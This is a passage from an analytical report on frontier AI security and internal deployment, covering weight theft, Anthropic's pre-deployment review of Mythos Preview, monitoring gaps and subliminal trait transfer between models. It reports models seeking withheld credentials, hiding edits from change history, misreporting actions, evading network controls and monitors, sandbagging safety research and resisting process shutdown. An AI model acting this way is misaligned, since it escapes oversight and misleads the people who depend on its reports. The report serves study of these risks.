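Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This stops any unapproved transfer, whereas a bandwidth limit only slows transfers. A careful intruder would look for the routes that are still approved. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal service with a legitimate purpose. Anthropic's decisions to retire shared internal services and make the rest verify each other's identity address this kind of weakness.

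For this work, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of training, and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. The company has not published a measure of how much harder its weights are to steal as a result.

The effort concentrated on Anthropic's own systems and overlooked tests, especially those that outside companies ran, where the July incidents came to light. Those incidents did not expose any weights, but an outside tester's environment is one more place that a company has to secure.

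### What SL5 would require

RAND judged in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed plan since then. Security staff from several AI companies helped shape it. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

The draft would put development, training and internal use on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, only machines in zones called weight enclaves could read the weights of the most sensitive models. Each enclave would occupy a single building and run only code that the company had tested and signed. A physical limit on its outbound connection would prevent the theft of weights even if every other defence failed. Staff would use encrypted disks to move anything too large for that connection. Nobody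 could enter the most sensitive areas alone.

Some of this conflicts with how companies now work. Training one model across several sites may become infeasible if large transfers have to go by disk. Current chips also lack some of the protection the draft calls for. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on another processor to help keep their memory private, and chip makers' security promises generally exclude physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help.

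The draft treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider that might try to copy itself out of the company. Many of the same barriers would apply, but this version has no measures designed for that case, which is a gap given how quickly agents obtained administrator access at Hugging Face.

Anthropic has gone back and forth on isolating its networks. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its earlier targets, records that it postponed the first stage of the isolation project from May to September to concentrate on general hardening. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, but had done little on physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, and it had a working prototype that checks whether answers come from the right weights.

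Putting ordinary weaknesses first was sensible, since an intruder will use the easiest route. But AI may be able to automate research before stronger security is in place. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Its deadline for most of its planned security improvements is 1 July 2027, and the group behind the SL5 draft is aiming for 2028 or 2029. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology also expects automated AI research to arrive before SL5 on the default path.

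A company has to review its security before the training run that could produce a dangerous model, and the reviewers need the power to delay that run until the defences exist. Waiting until the model appears is too late, because buildings and chips take years to plan. The SL5 group hopes only to make the final switch possible within six months of a decision, which is a long time to leave a finished model under weaker protection.

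### Known leaks and thefts

No intruder is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a frontier model from a leading AI company, but weights have leaked. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

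An incident in April 2026 involved a model closer to the current frontier, but the people responsible gained access to the model, not its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological questions. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, which was possible because the model was still running on its own servers. If the contractors had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have contained the loss even after receiving the tip.

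The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. RAND notes that the most advanced intruders usually stay in a system for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that most of the state attacks they knew about had never become public.

A company might not learn of a theft until a copy turns up. Brown and colleagues recommend forensic watermarks, which are patterns hidden in the weights to identify their owner. Watermarks are inexpensive and fairly hard to remove. They could help investigators trace a leak or deter an employee from selling a copy, but they don't help the company get a stolen copy back.

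### How much harm a stolen copy can do

A sceptic might still doubt that an unrecoverable copy matters much, because a thief needs expensive computers to run it and newer models will soon surpass it.

The need for computers offers limited protection, because running a model is far cheaper than training one. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimated running cost of under half a cent per 1,000 tokens. The hypothetical 1-terabyte model would fit in the memory of a single server with eight chips of 192 gigabytes each. A lack of chips would stop a criminal group from selling the model to millions of customers or setting 100,000 agents to work on AI research, but not from using one copy to plan one attack. The states most capable of stealing weights tend to have data centres already.

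A better objection is that a copy of the weights loses value as it ages. Commercial rivals clearly want the newest model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how the Chinese company MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax was copying Claude through the product, not stealing weights, but the switch suggests how quickly an older model loses its appeal to a competitor. Rinberg and colleagues similarly point out that a slow leak of weights may take so long that the model is no longer valuable when the last piece arrives.

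Stolen model weights do not lose their abilities over time. According to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI security landscape*, Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a standard test of hacking ability. A stolen copy of Mythos would work against fewer targets as defenders used newer models to repair their software, but many organisations repair slowly. RAND gives the example of SamSam, a ransomware campaign that ran from 2015 to 2018 and exploited flaws made public between 2010 and 2012.

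Biological weapons are worse in this respect. Better vaccines and detection would eventually reduce the danger, but they take much longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, can greatly reduce the long-term harm from a theft of weights. If an open model with the same abilities appears six months after the theft, the theft has added about six months of possible misuse, and after that others can get the same abilities for free. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short guide for people considering work on the problem, notes that most known frontier models from China are open-weight. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports researchers' view that such models are closing the gap between China and the United States.

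Six months can still be enough for a thief to do a great deal of damage before open models catch up, because attackers could exploit software flaws quickly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A thief could have used Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still limiting it to selected partners. An open model may also be behind in the ability that makes the stolen one dangerous, even if the two have similar overall scores.

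How long the theft of a model matters depends on the harm. The loss is permanent, but the damage to a company's commercial lead mostly fades within a year or so, unless the thief uses the model to build something better in the meantime. For attacks on computer systems, most of the damage could come in the first months, before the model is outdated. A model that helps people make biological weapons stays dangerous for as long as defences against those weapons are poor, even after better models come out.

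## Giving staff and internal systems access to a new model

A company's own staff are usually the first to use a new model. They connect it to real code and machines, which creates risks even if good security keeps outsiders from stealing the weights.

### How internal use differs from testing

Staff running a test choose the task, watch the result and can usually discard the computing environment afterwards. When the model is used internally, many people set their own tasks, some of which run for hours, and the model works on systems the company depends on.

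According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff used the model for research, model training, security and customer safeguards, sometimes with frequent human involvement and sometimes without. The model could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days, though not always reliably. The company assessed whether it might plant flaws in code, copy itself out or keep running without permission, and concluded that limits on the model's access were not enough alone to rule out any of these.

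People working for a company may also face fewer filters than its customers do. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off in contractors' chats with its models for eleven months, until April 2026. However, Anthropic says it can monitor use inside the company far better than use by other organisations.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that developers typically use a model internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic has no plans to release "Model 2", which Axios described as apparently more powerful than Mythos, so it will probably only ever be used internally. A model that is never released never gets a pre-release review, so the decision to give staff access is the last chance to prevent its use.

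### Withdrawing access leaves the model's work in place

A company can withdraw access to a new model quickly because the model runs on the company's servers, but this does not undo what the model has already done. Withdrawing access takes minutes in principle, though OpenAI took days to find every copy of its research model.

Code is the easiest of these traces to deal with, because version-control software records each change and can restore any earlier state. But other people build on the changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model adds 500 changes a day to a company's code for six weeks before staff discover that it can't be trusted. If one engineer can check 20 changes a day, 50 engineers would need 21 days to check all 21,000. The company could instead restore the code to its state before the model's first change, but it would lose six weeks of everyone's work.

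Either approach requires an accurate record of what the model changed. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, to avoid a second review, once tried to claim that a human had written its code.

Changes to infrastructure, such as new accounts, permissions and network settings, are harder to find. At OpenAI, later agents regained access through material that earlier agents had left behind. Rebuilding everything from a clean state is safer than searching for individual changes, but more expensive.

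A company can replace an exposed password or key, which makes the leaked one useless. If a model posts confidential material publicly, staff can delete the page but may never learn who copied it.

### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Before it introduced the 24-hour review for Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff start using a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Early versions could go straight into the company's coding tools, including a mode in which software, instead of a person, approves most of an agent's actions.

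During the review, the company kept the first usable version out of its agent tools and let only a small group test it. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability, which is the study of a model's internal workings, ran roughly a dozen quick assessments in parallel. These included:

- an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a variant in which researchers suppressed the model's awareness that it was in a test
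- tests of its ability to evade safeguards
- checks for deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous capabilities
- measurements of how well it could reason without writing anything down
- a replay of a week of real requests that staff had sent to coding agents
- a review of its recent behaviour in reinforcement learning
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal model weights or the company's most important encryption keys

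The team combined its findings into a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block. Staff could not use the model as an agent until these leaders approved it, so the review was a real checkpoint. But the same leaders ran the research that the model was supposed to speed up, and Anthropic mentions no outside reviewer.

The team found no evidence that the model had consistent goals of its own that conflicted with the company's. It refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. In one case it received malicious instructions and reported them to the user instead of following them.

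Other results were less reassuring. Mythos Preview was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without alerting a monitor. It could also do more reasoning without writing it down, so a bad plan might not appear in its written reasoning. Sometimes it reported steps it had not carried out or submitted proofs it had identified as wrong. The team still recommended internal use, which began on 24 February 2026.

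### The incidents that followed

Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. Nearly all, including the most serious, involved versions earlier than the one it gave to partners.

In several cases the model searched for and found credentials that staff had deliberately withheld. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it stopped every user's similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. It also once posted internal technical material on a public page, against the wishes of the person it was working for. In rare cases it tried to hide what it had done, once by keeping its edits out of the change history.

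Anthropic could restart the evaluations, replace the credentials and take down the public page, but anyone who had read the page would still know what it said. The hidden edits may be the most worrying for a company that wants to reverse a model's work, because it would rely on the change history to do so.

After investigating, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no separate hidden goal. The company considered the risk manageable, but said that being surprised in this way set "a concerning precedent".

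The company also considers Mythos Preview its best-aligned model up to that point, but probably also the one that posed the greatest alignment risk. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Staff gave Mythos Preview harder work and checked on it less often. If a new model is half as likely to do something reckless on each task, but staff give it four times as many tasks, the number of reckless acts doubles. Each one may also do more damage, because the model is more capable.

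### Why a day of testing missed the worst behaviour

Anthropic says the 24-hour review did not catch the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only later, in monitored internal use. The review missed it partly because it arose in long working sessions on networked computers, which the automated audit imitated poorly, and partly because a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of work that the whole company would give the model. The deadline also encouraged the team to look for blatant failures.

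The worst behaviour was also very rare. If it occurs in a fraction *p* of sessions, and each session is independent of the others, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* sessions is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Anthropic's monitoring found clear attempts at concealment in fewer than one in a million sessions with its coding tool. If the rate were exactly one in a million, testers who ran 100,000 ordinary sessions would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case. They would need about 3 million sessions for a 95% chance. For behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, about 30,000 sessions would give them the same 95% chance.

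Testers can improve these odds by creating situations in which the model is more likely to misbehave. But if the behaviour appears only after hours of work and the simulated sessions are short, *p* is close to zero in the tests, however many the team runs.

The replay of real requests resembled normal work more closely, but staff had written those requests for older models. They later gave Mythos Preview more freedom than those models, so the replay could not show how it would behave with that freedom.

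The training records contained hints, since the model had tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes, usually to download something that would make its task easier, and had succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic had noticed some loosely similar behaviour before internal use began, but did not know whether it would carry over to real work.

The review also covered only one version of the model, and staff used several more as training continued. Much of that training seems to have improved the model's behaviour, but it could have made the behaviour worse, and an approval given on 24 February would not have revealed that.

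### What changed for later models

Anthropic said in April that it would repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals beforehand and more tests inside the tools staff use. Its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has no separate section on such a review. In the card, Anthropic reports that staff made substantial use of early versions and that it monitored most internal traffic.

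Mythos 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview had. In one case, it bypassed a network control after writing in its reasoning that this could count as evading security. In another, several agents accidentally given the same workspace shut down one another's processes and disguised their own to keep them running. Anthropic found no sign of a long-term plan to deceive anyone. It reports seeing circumventions in less than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses.

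Claude Opus 5 followed in July. Anthropic judged it no more capable overall than Fable 5, so a gate triggered only by a jump in capability would not have applied to it. That would be a flaw in the gate, because equally capable models can learn different behaviors in training.

The review reappeared in August in a different form. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), describes the company's account of how it handled Model 2. Anthropic tried the model in a few places with better controls before allowing wide internal use. The review was short and consisted mostly of discussions among the people responsible. Its evidence came mostly or entirely from older checkpoints.

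The limited trial improves on the February procedure, in which access went from a small group to widespread use after one day. Relying on older checkpoints is a step backwards, because reviewers need to know about the version that staff will use. The same company report raised its rating of overall misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the summer's cybersecurity incidents.

### Whether use or evidence should come first

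The experience with Mythos Preview is a good argument for treating internal use as a test. The most serious problems appeared only during internal use, and Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response. Internal use also produced better tests for the next model. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 by continuing recorded sessions of real work on isolated computers with copies of the company's code. The tests included 86 scenarios based on sessions that had offered a particularly good opportunity to undermine the company or its safety research. Models seem to have difficulty distinguishing these tests from normal use, and Anthropic could not have built them without a record of real sessions.

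The argument against this is that the company learned by exposing the systems where a failure would be most serious. thezvi suggests that internal deployment may be the biggest danger, in which case the main review should come before most staff get access. Better tests strengthen this case. In February, Anthropic could say it had no realistic substitute for internal use. These tests are now a partial substitute, and the company could spend longer on them before giving a new model access to anything important.

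According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started operating on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made these operations very hard to stop. The companies took part in the assessment voluntarily and could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it.

Stix and colleagues made the broader case for controls on internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper for Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. They worried that a company might use a misaligned model in its own research and gradually lose control of what it was building. Their proposals include written rules on who may use an internal model and for what, and an oversight body within the company. They note that companies in other safety-critical industries have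 to follow rules on dangerous products well before selling them.

They were also concerned about concentration of power. A company could extend its lead by automating research without hiring many people or releasing a product, so governments and the public might not notice. In their worst case, a small group uses this advantage to escape democratic control. Such a group would have no reason to switch the model off, even if doing so would take only minutes, so this case fails the test of whether a company would be willing to undo the step. It is also the best reason to involve someone outside the company in the decision. The scenario is still hypothetical. Model 2 matches its starting point, a stronger model that only insiders can use, but Anthropic describes Model 2 as only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

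A company can grant access in stages, starting with the kinds whose effects it knows how to reverse and requiring more evidence before granting the rest. But a limited trial may miss behaviour that appears only with broad access, as the 24-hour review did. Giving the model broad access to copies of real systems can reveal some of this behaviour without putting the originals at risk.

### What monitoring can and cannot do

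Staged access works only if someone notices problems. Anthropic's main system for this reviews models' actions after they happen. According to thezvi, one of its monitors checks a quarter of the potentially significant actions taken through the most common coding tools. Other monitors cover more of the traffic but check less of each exchange. Researchers then read about 50 of the most suspicious sessions each week.

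A second filtering stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the real problems. The company disclosed that unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring on one occasion.

A delay matters little if the model has made a bad change to a draft, since staff can discard the draft the next day, but it matters a great deal if the model has published confidential material. A company needs controls that block actions like that before they happen. After some early versions of Mythos Preview put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open, Anthropic added filters and network controls. It did not expect its blocking software to remove the risk entirely, and urged partners not to use the model where reckless actions could do harm that is hard to reverse.

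### Which forms of access a company can take back

| Access | What may remain after the company withdraws it | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, with misuse filters | Bad advice that staff have followed | Usually, at low cost |
| Chat, without misuse filters | Dangerous knowledge that a user has gained | No |
| Read-only, with no outside connection | Internal notes and summaries | Yes |
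| Read-only, with an outside connection | Secrets that have left the company | No, except for passwords and keys replaced before anyone uses them |
| Write access to a separate copy | Changes that staff have not yet accepted | Yes |
| Write access to shared code or infrastructure | Changes that other work depends on | Yes, at a cost that rises with time |
| Production credentials | Effects on live services, customer data and other organisations | Often no |

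Production credentials are the passwords and keys that give access to a company's live systems. A model that holds them can immediately delete data or send messages to customers. The company may be able to restore the data from a backup, but it cannot unsend the messages.

Most staff could have early access to a new model through filtered chat and through agents that work on separate copies of the code. Before the model gets production credentials, or can both read secrets and reach the outside world, reviewers should have evidence of how it behaves in long sessions on realistic copies of the company's systems. Write access to shared code falls between these cases, and a company can allow it sooner if a person approves each change, although such approval becomes impractical when models write most of the code.

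Software has to enforce read-only access, because a model may ignore an instruction not to write. Staff told an earlier version of Mythos Preview to take only read-only actions, but it tried to post a comment on GitHub, with a note falsely calling the command a dry run. The software blocked the command, and the model then claimed the attempt had been an accident.

The table also assumes that a model has only the access its users gave it. Mythos Preview found credentials that staff had withheld, so reviewers need to consider what further access a model could obtain using the access it was given. Anthropic did not allow Mythos Preview to manage access controls, which determine what each person and program may do. This permission deserves particular care because a model that had it could restore its own access after staff withdrew it.

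## Using a model to build the next one

Much of the work that staff give a new model goes into building its successor. They can withdraw the model's access in minutes, but by then it may have written training data, graded other models or changed the code that will train the next one. Flaws in that work can end up in the successor's weights, where they are much harder to correct.

### How much of the work models do

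Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which draws on a securities filing. Engineers still direct and review that work, so the share of research that a model leads is probably a better measure of its influence on later models. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used ratings from its own models to make this estimate, so the figure partly depends on Claude's assessment of its own work.

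OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI has also used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for new Codex releases. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

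These figures measure how much work models do. How far a model's flaws reach its successors depends on the kind of work.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic training data is text, code or worked solutions that one model writes to train another. The second model picks up skills from this data, and may also pick up the first model's mistakes and habits. Distillation passes on more of the first model, because it trains the second specifically to imitate the first.

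Companies can keep good records of synthetic data by labelling each file with the model that wrote it and the training runs that used it. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose whether their internal models generate training data and how those models relate to public ones, partly so that outsiders can trace behaviour from one model generation to the next. But web pages contain more and more unlabelled text from models, so a company may be training on an older model's output without knowing.

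Some forms of distillation leave a less complete record. A language model picks each token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only its own probabilities for each next token, which the student learns to match. The training text therefore contains only the student's writing, and a full record would also have to include the teacher's probabilities at every position. For the small models studied in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), that means about 50,000 numbers per token. Some distillation methods keep only the teacher's few highest probabilities to save storage or computing.

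Deleting training data does not change a model that has already learned from it. To remove the data's influence completely, the company has to return to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on that data and train again without it.

Checking the data before training takes less work than fixing the model afterwards. In April 2026, Anthropic ran automatic filters over much of its training data, and staff spot-checked it by hand. The company rated this as weak protection against a model deliberately poisoning its successor's data, and relied more on its judgement that Mythos Preview was unlikely to try. It treated accidental inheritance separately, because training on a wide range of a model's transcripts often passes on that model's tendencies without any deliberate attempt.

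Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of older Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. The oldest of these models had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. A training decision from several generations back may therefore still affect what staff can see in a new model's written reasoning.

### Subliminal learning

A filter can only remove content it detects. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data*.

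The main experiment runs as follows:

1. Researchers give a model a trait, such as a love of owls, through instructions or extra training. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. Researchers train the student, a fresh copy of the model the teacher came from, on the answers that remain.
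5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The filter removed between 23% and 38% of the answers, and each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. These answers contained only numbers, but many students came to share the teacher's favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example of how such a student talks. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers.

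The likely explanation is that a teacher trained to favor owls differs slightly from the original model in all its outputs, including the numbers it generates. When the student learns to match those numbers, its weights move in roughly the same direction as the teacher's did, so it comes to favor owls too. Cloud and colleagues proved a limited version of this. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, a small enough step towards imitating it, on any data, cannot make the student less like the teacher by the measure used to train the teacher.

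The signal that carries a preference can be very simple. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. No reviewer would find anything wrong with these sequences, but they still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in one family of small models and 5% to 36% in another.

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer generally required the teacher and student to share a base model, the pretrained model from which each is trained. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this, reporting no transfer for any of three animals when Qwen students were trained on numbers from OLMo teachers, or OLMo students on numbers from Qwen teachers.

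### How far the finding reaches

Later experiments suggest the effect is more durable. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the process for ten generations, each time training a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B on the previous generation's numbers. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and to 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

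They then removed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. The tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. Staff who tested only the model's behaviour, and only without that prompt, would have concluded that the trait was gone.

The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, although it remained far below the teacher's 97.6% accuracy. The paper also reports that backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only with a particular trigger, transferred.

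These results may not apply directly to frontier models. Vo and colleagues tested one harmless trait in one small model across three chains, two of which they selected because the teacher's answers mostly survived the filter. Most of the follow-up experiments also used low-rank fine-tuning (most commonly LoRA), which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect disappears when researchers train all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters.

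They also found that a preference can pass from teacher to student without a shared base. When the two models were identical, 97% of the training runs produced a student with a stronger preference than any comparison student, and the median gain in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, 19% of runs produced such a student, with a median gain of 0.8 points. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can also pass between models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. Real synthetic data is usually broad, so these answers may be closer to what companies train on than number sequences are.

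The risk therefore depends a good deal on how a company builds the successor. Hidden transfer is strongest when the successor is trained from the same base model as the teacher. If the company instead pretrains a new base from scratch, hidden transfer should be much weaker, and the larger concern is ordinary transfer through readable content in the successor's training data.

### Grading and rewards

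A model can also influence its successor by grading it. In reinforcement learning, a grader model often scores each of the successor's attempts, and training reinforces whatever scored well, including anything the grader scored well by mistake. When Anthropic tested its training monitors in April, they caught about 90% of the cheating methods it tried. One method they did not reliably catch was stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it, and rewarding this teaches the successor to bluff.

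A model can pick up a hidden trait from another model's scores alone. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a student model that took on a judge model's preference without seeing any text the judge had written. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference between this judge's scores and another judge's. They detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model, which suggests that using a judge from another model family would be a simple precaution. It would not protect the successor from the judge's ordinary errors.

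A company can log every score with the version of the judge that gave it. The log helps the company find out when it began using a bad judge, but scores give a reviewer even less to inspect than text does. To remove the judge's influence, the company has to return to a checkpoint from before it used that judge and repeat the training with a better judge.

### The chain-of-thought error at Anthropic

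Reward code calculates the model's score in reinforcement learning, sometimes with the help of a judge model. It should have access to the model's answer or the result of its actions, but not its chain of thought, because training on the chain of thought can teach the model to hide its actual reasoning. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error at Anthropic gave the reward code access to the chain of thought too. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems.

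The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Faulty training code affected each model separately, and as far as is known, the error did not pass from one to another. A single bug can damage a whole generation of models this way. Later models could still inherit the effects if they learn from these models' transcripts, as Mythos Preview learned from those of older models. Mythos Preview was already in use when Anthropic disclosed the error in April.

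Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, though it thinks the error could plausibly have affected the model's ability to keep secrets. On SHADE-Arena, a test of hidden side tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of cases where it reasoned at length, compared with about 0% for earlier models. A more capable model might have improved on this test even without the error. In another test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well, so it was probably not hiding information in its choice of words. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to train a second Mythos Preview without the error and compare the two.

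Anthropic traced the error to several misconfigurations and rebuilt the training code, but kept the models. In April, the automatic reviewer that checks changes to the company's code still used Opus 4.6. Anthropic judged that its errors posed no significant safety risk in a model at Mythos Preview's level, but said the same standard of care would not be enough for more capable models.

### Why code and research decisions are harder to trace

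Anthropic could at least count the episodes that the error affected. Such a count is often impossible when the flaw is in code or a research decision that a model contributed.

Staff can usually learn from the change history what changed in the training code and when, but not what the change did to the weights. A new line in a data filter might slightly alter which of a billion documents the successor is trained on, and its effect mixes with the effects of hundreds of other changes. If a data file is suspect, staff know exactly what to leave out next time, but to find out whether a suspect code change mattered, they may have to train a model with and without it, which is usually practical only at a small scale.

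Code review catches some flaws before they take effect. As of April, people at Anthropic reviewed the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development, but only some research code. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose the proportion of changes to their training systems that a human expert reviews. This figure would be useful to know at a company where a model writes nearly all the code.

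Choices about which experiments to run leave even less of a record. Suppose a model proposes five experiments and staff run all of them. The company's records will contain the five results, but no trace of a sixth experiment that the model left out, even if it would have changed the successor's design. If staff later discover that the advice was bad, they can't restore their earlier beliefs from a checkpoint. They have to redo the research, and other projects will already have used some of the original conclusions.

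Anthropic considered how much damage a model could do by deliberately working badly on safety research. It thought such sabotage was unlikely to lead staff to fundamentally wrong conclusions about their main projects, or to make an experiment take more than four times as long, because people still checked the important results. It expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable and staff check less. It also expects monitoring to work less well on hypotheses and interpretations of results than on code.

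When a model writes or grades its successor's safety tests, it affects what the company believes about the successor but doesn't change the successor's weights. If the two models share a blind spot, the tests may miss it. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items when researchers presented the work as safety research and about 16% when they presented it as capabilities research, and that the model did not disclose the difference in effort. The company can keep the tests and rerun them with an independent grader, which costs far less than retraining. Decisions based on the first results, such as giving the successor access to live systems, may be harder to reverse.

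### What retraining would cost

A hypothetical company's training runs each last 100 days. Flawed data enters one run on day 20, and nobody notices until the run is over. The last clean checkpoint dates from day 20, so going back to it discards 80 days of training.

If nobody notices at that point either, and the finished model supplies data throughout another 100-day run, no checkpoint from the second run is clean. The company has to repeat 80 days of the first run and all 100 days of the second, or 180 days in total. It has to repair the first model before repeating the second run, because the second run needs data from the repaired model.

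| When staff discover the flaw | Training to repeat |
|---|---|
| At the end of the first run | 80 days |
| At the end of a second run that used the first model's data from day 60 | 80 + 40 = 120 days |
| At the end of a second run that used the data throughout | 80 + 100 = 180 days |
| At the end of a third run that depended on the second in the same way | 80 + 100 + 100 = 280 days |

The company could abandon the first model and repeat only the second run, using data from an older model it trusted. It would then repeat 100 days instead of 180, but the new model would probably be less capable. All these figures assume that staff know which day the flawed data entered, which requires records that link each data file to the runs that used it.

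A cheaper option is to keep the successor and try to train the flaw out of it. Anthropic did something similar when early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed bad behaviour. It added training tasks that penalised the model for actions such as expanding its own permissions or destroying files to get round an obstacle. This can work for a fault that staff can see and describe. It is less reassuring for a hidden trait, because the owl experiments showed that a model can stop displaying a trait in one setting and still have it internally.

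Researchers are working on ways to find such traits directly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) presents a method for identifying hidden traits from the changes that low-rank training makes to a student, without the data that caused them. If methods like this work on frontier models, a company might check a successor for inherited flaws without knowing what to look for.

### Why a company may never choose to retrain

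In the hypothetical example, the repair is technically possible because the company has its checkpoints and knows which data was bad. But it would have to spend half a year remaking models it already has while its rivals built new ones.

Decisions so far fit this pattern. Anthropic gave up three days of Mythos Preview's training, and OpenAI abandoned a research model that it had never planned to release. Undoing the chain-of-thought error would have required retraining three models, and Anthropic instead fixed the code and carried on. That may have been the right decision, given how little evidence of harm it had. But companies will often have to weigh the large, easily calculated cost of retraining against an inherited flaw whose harm is uncertain until something goes wrong.

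If a company has kept records, it can therefore undo the use of a model to build its successor at first, though at a high cost. This becomes practically irreversible as later models come to depend on the result, because the company will no longer pay to undo it. The model's influence on research decisions that nobody recorded may be irreversible from the start. Looking for flaws costs least before the model contributes anything to a successor.

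### Anthropic's 14-day wait

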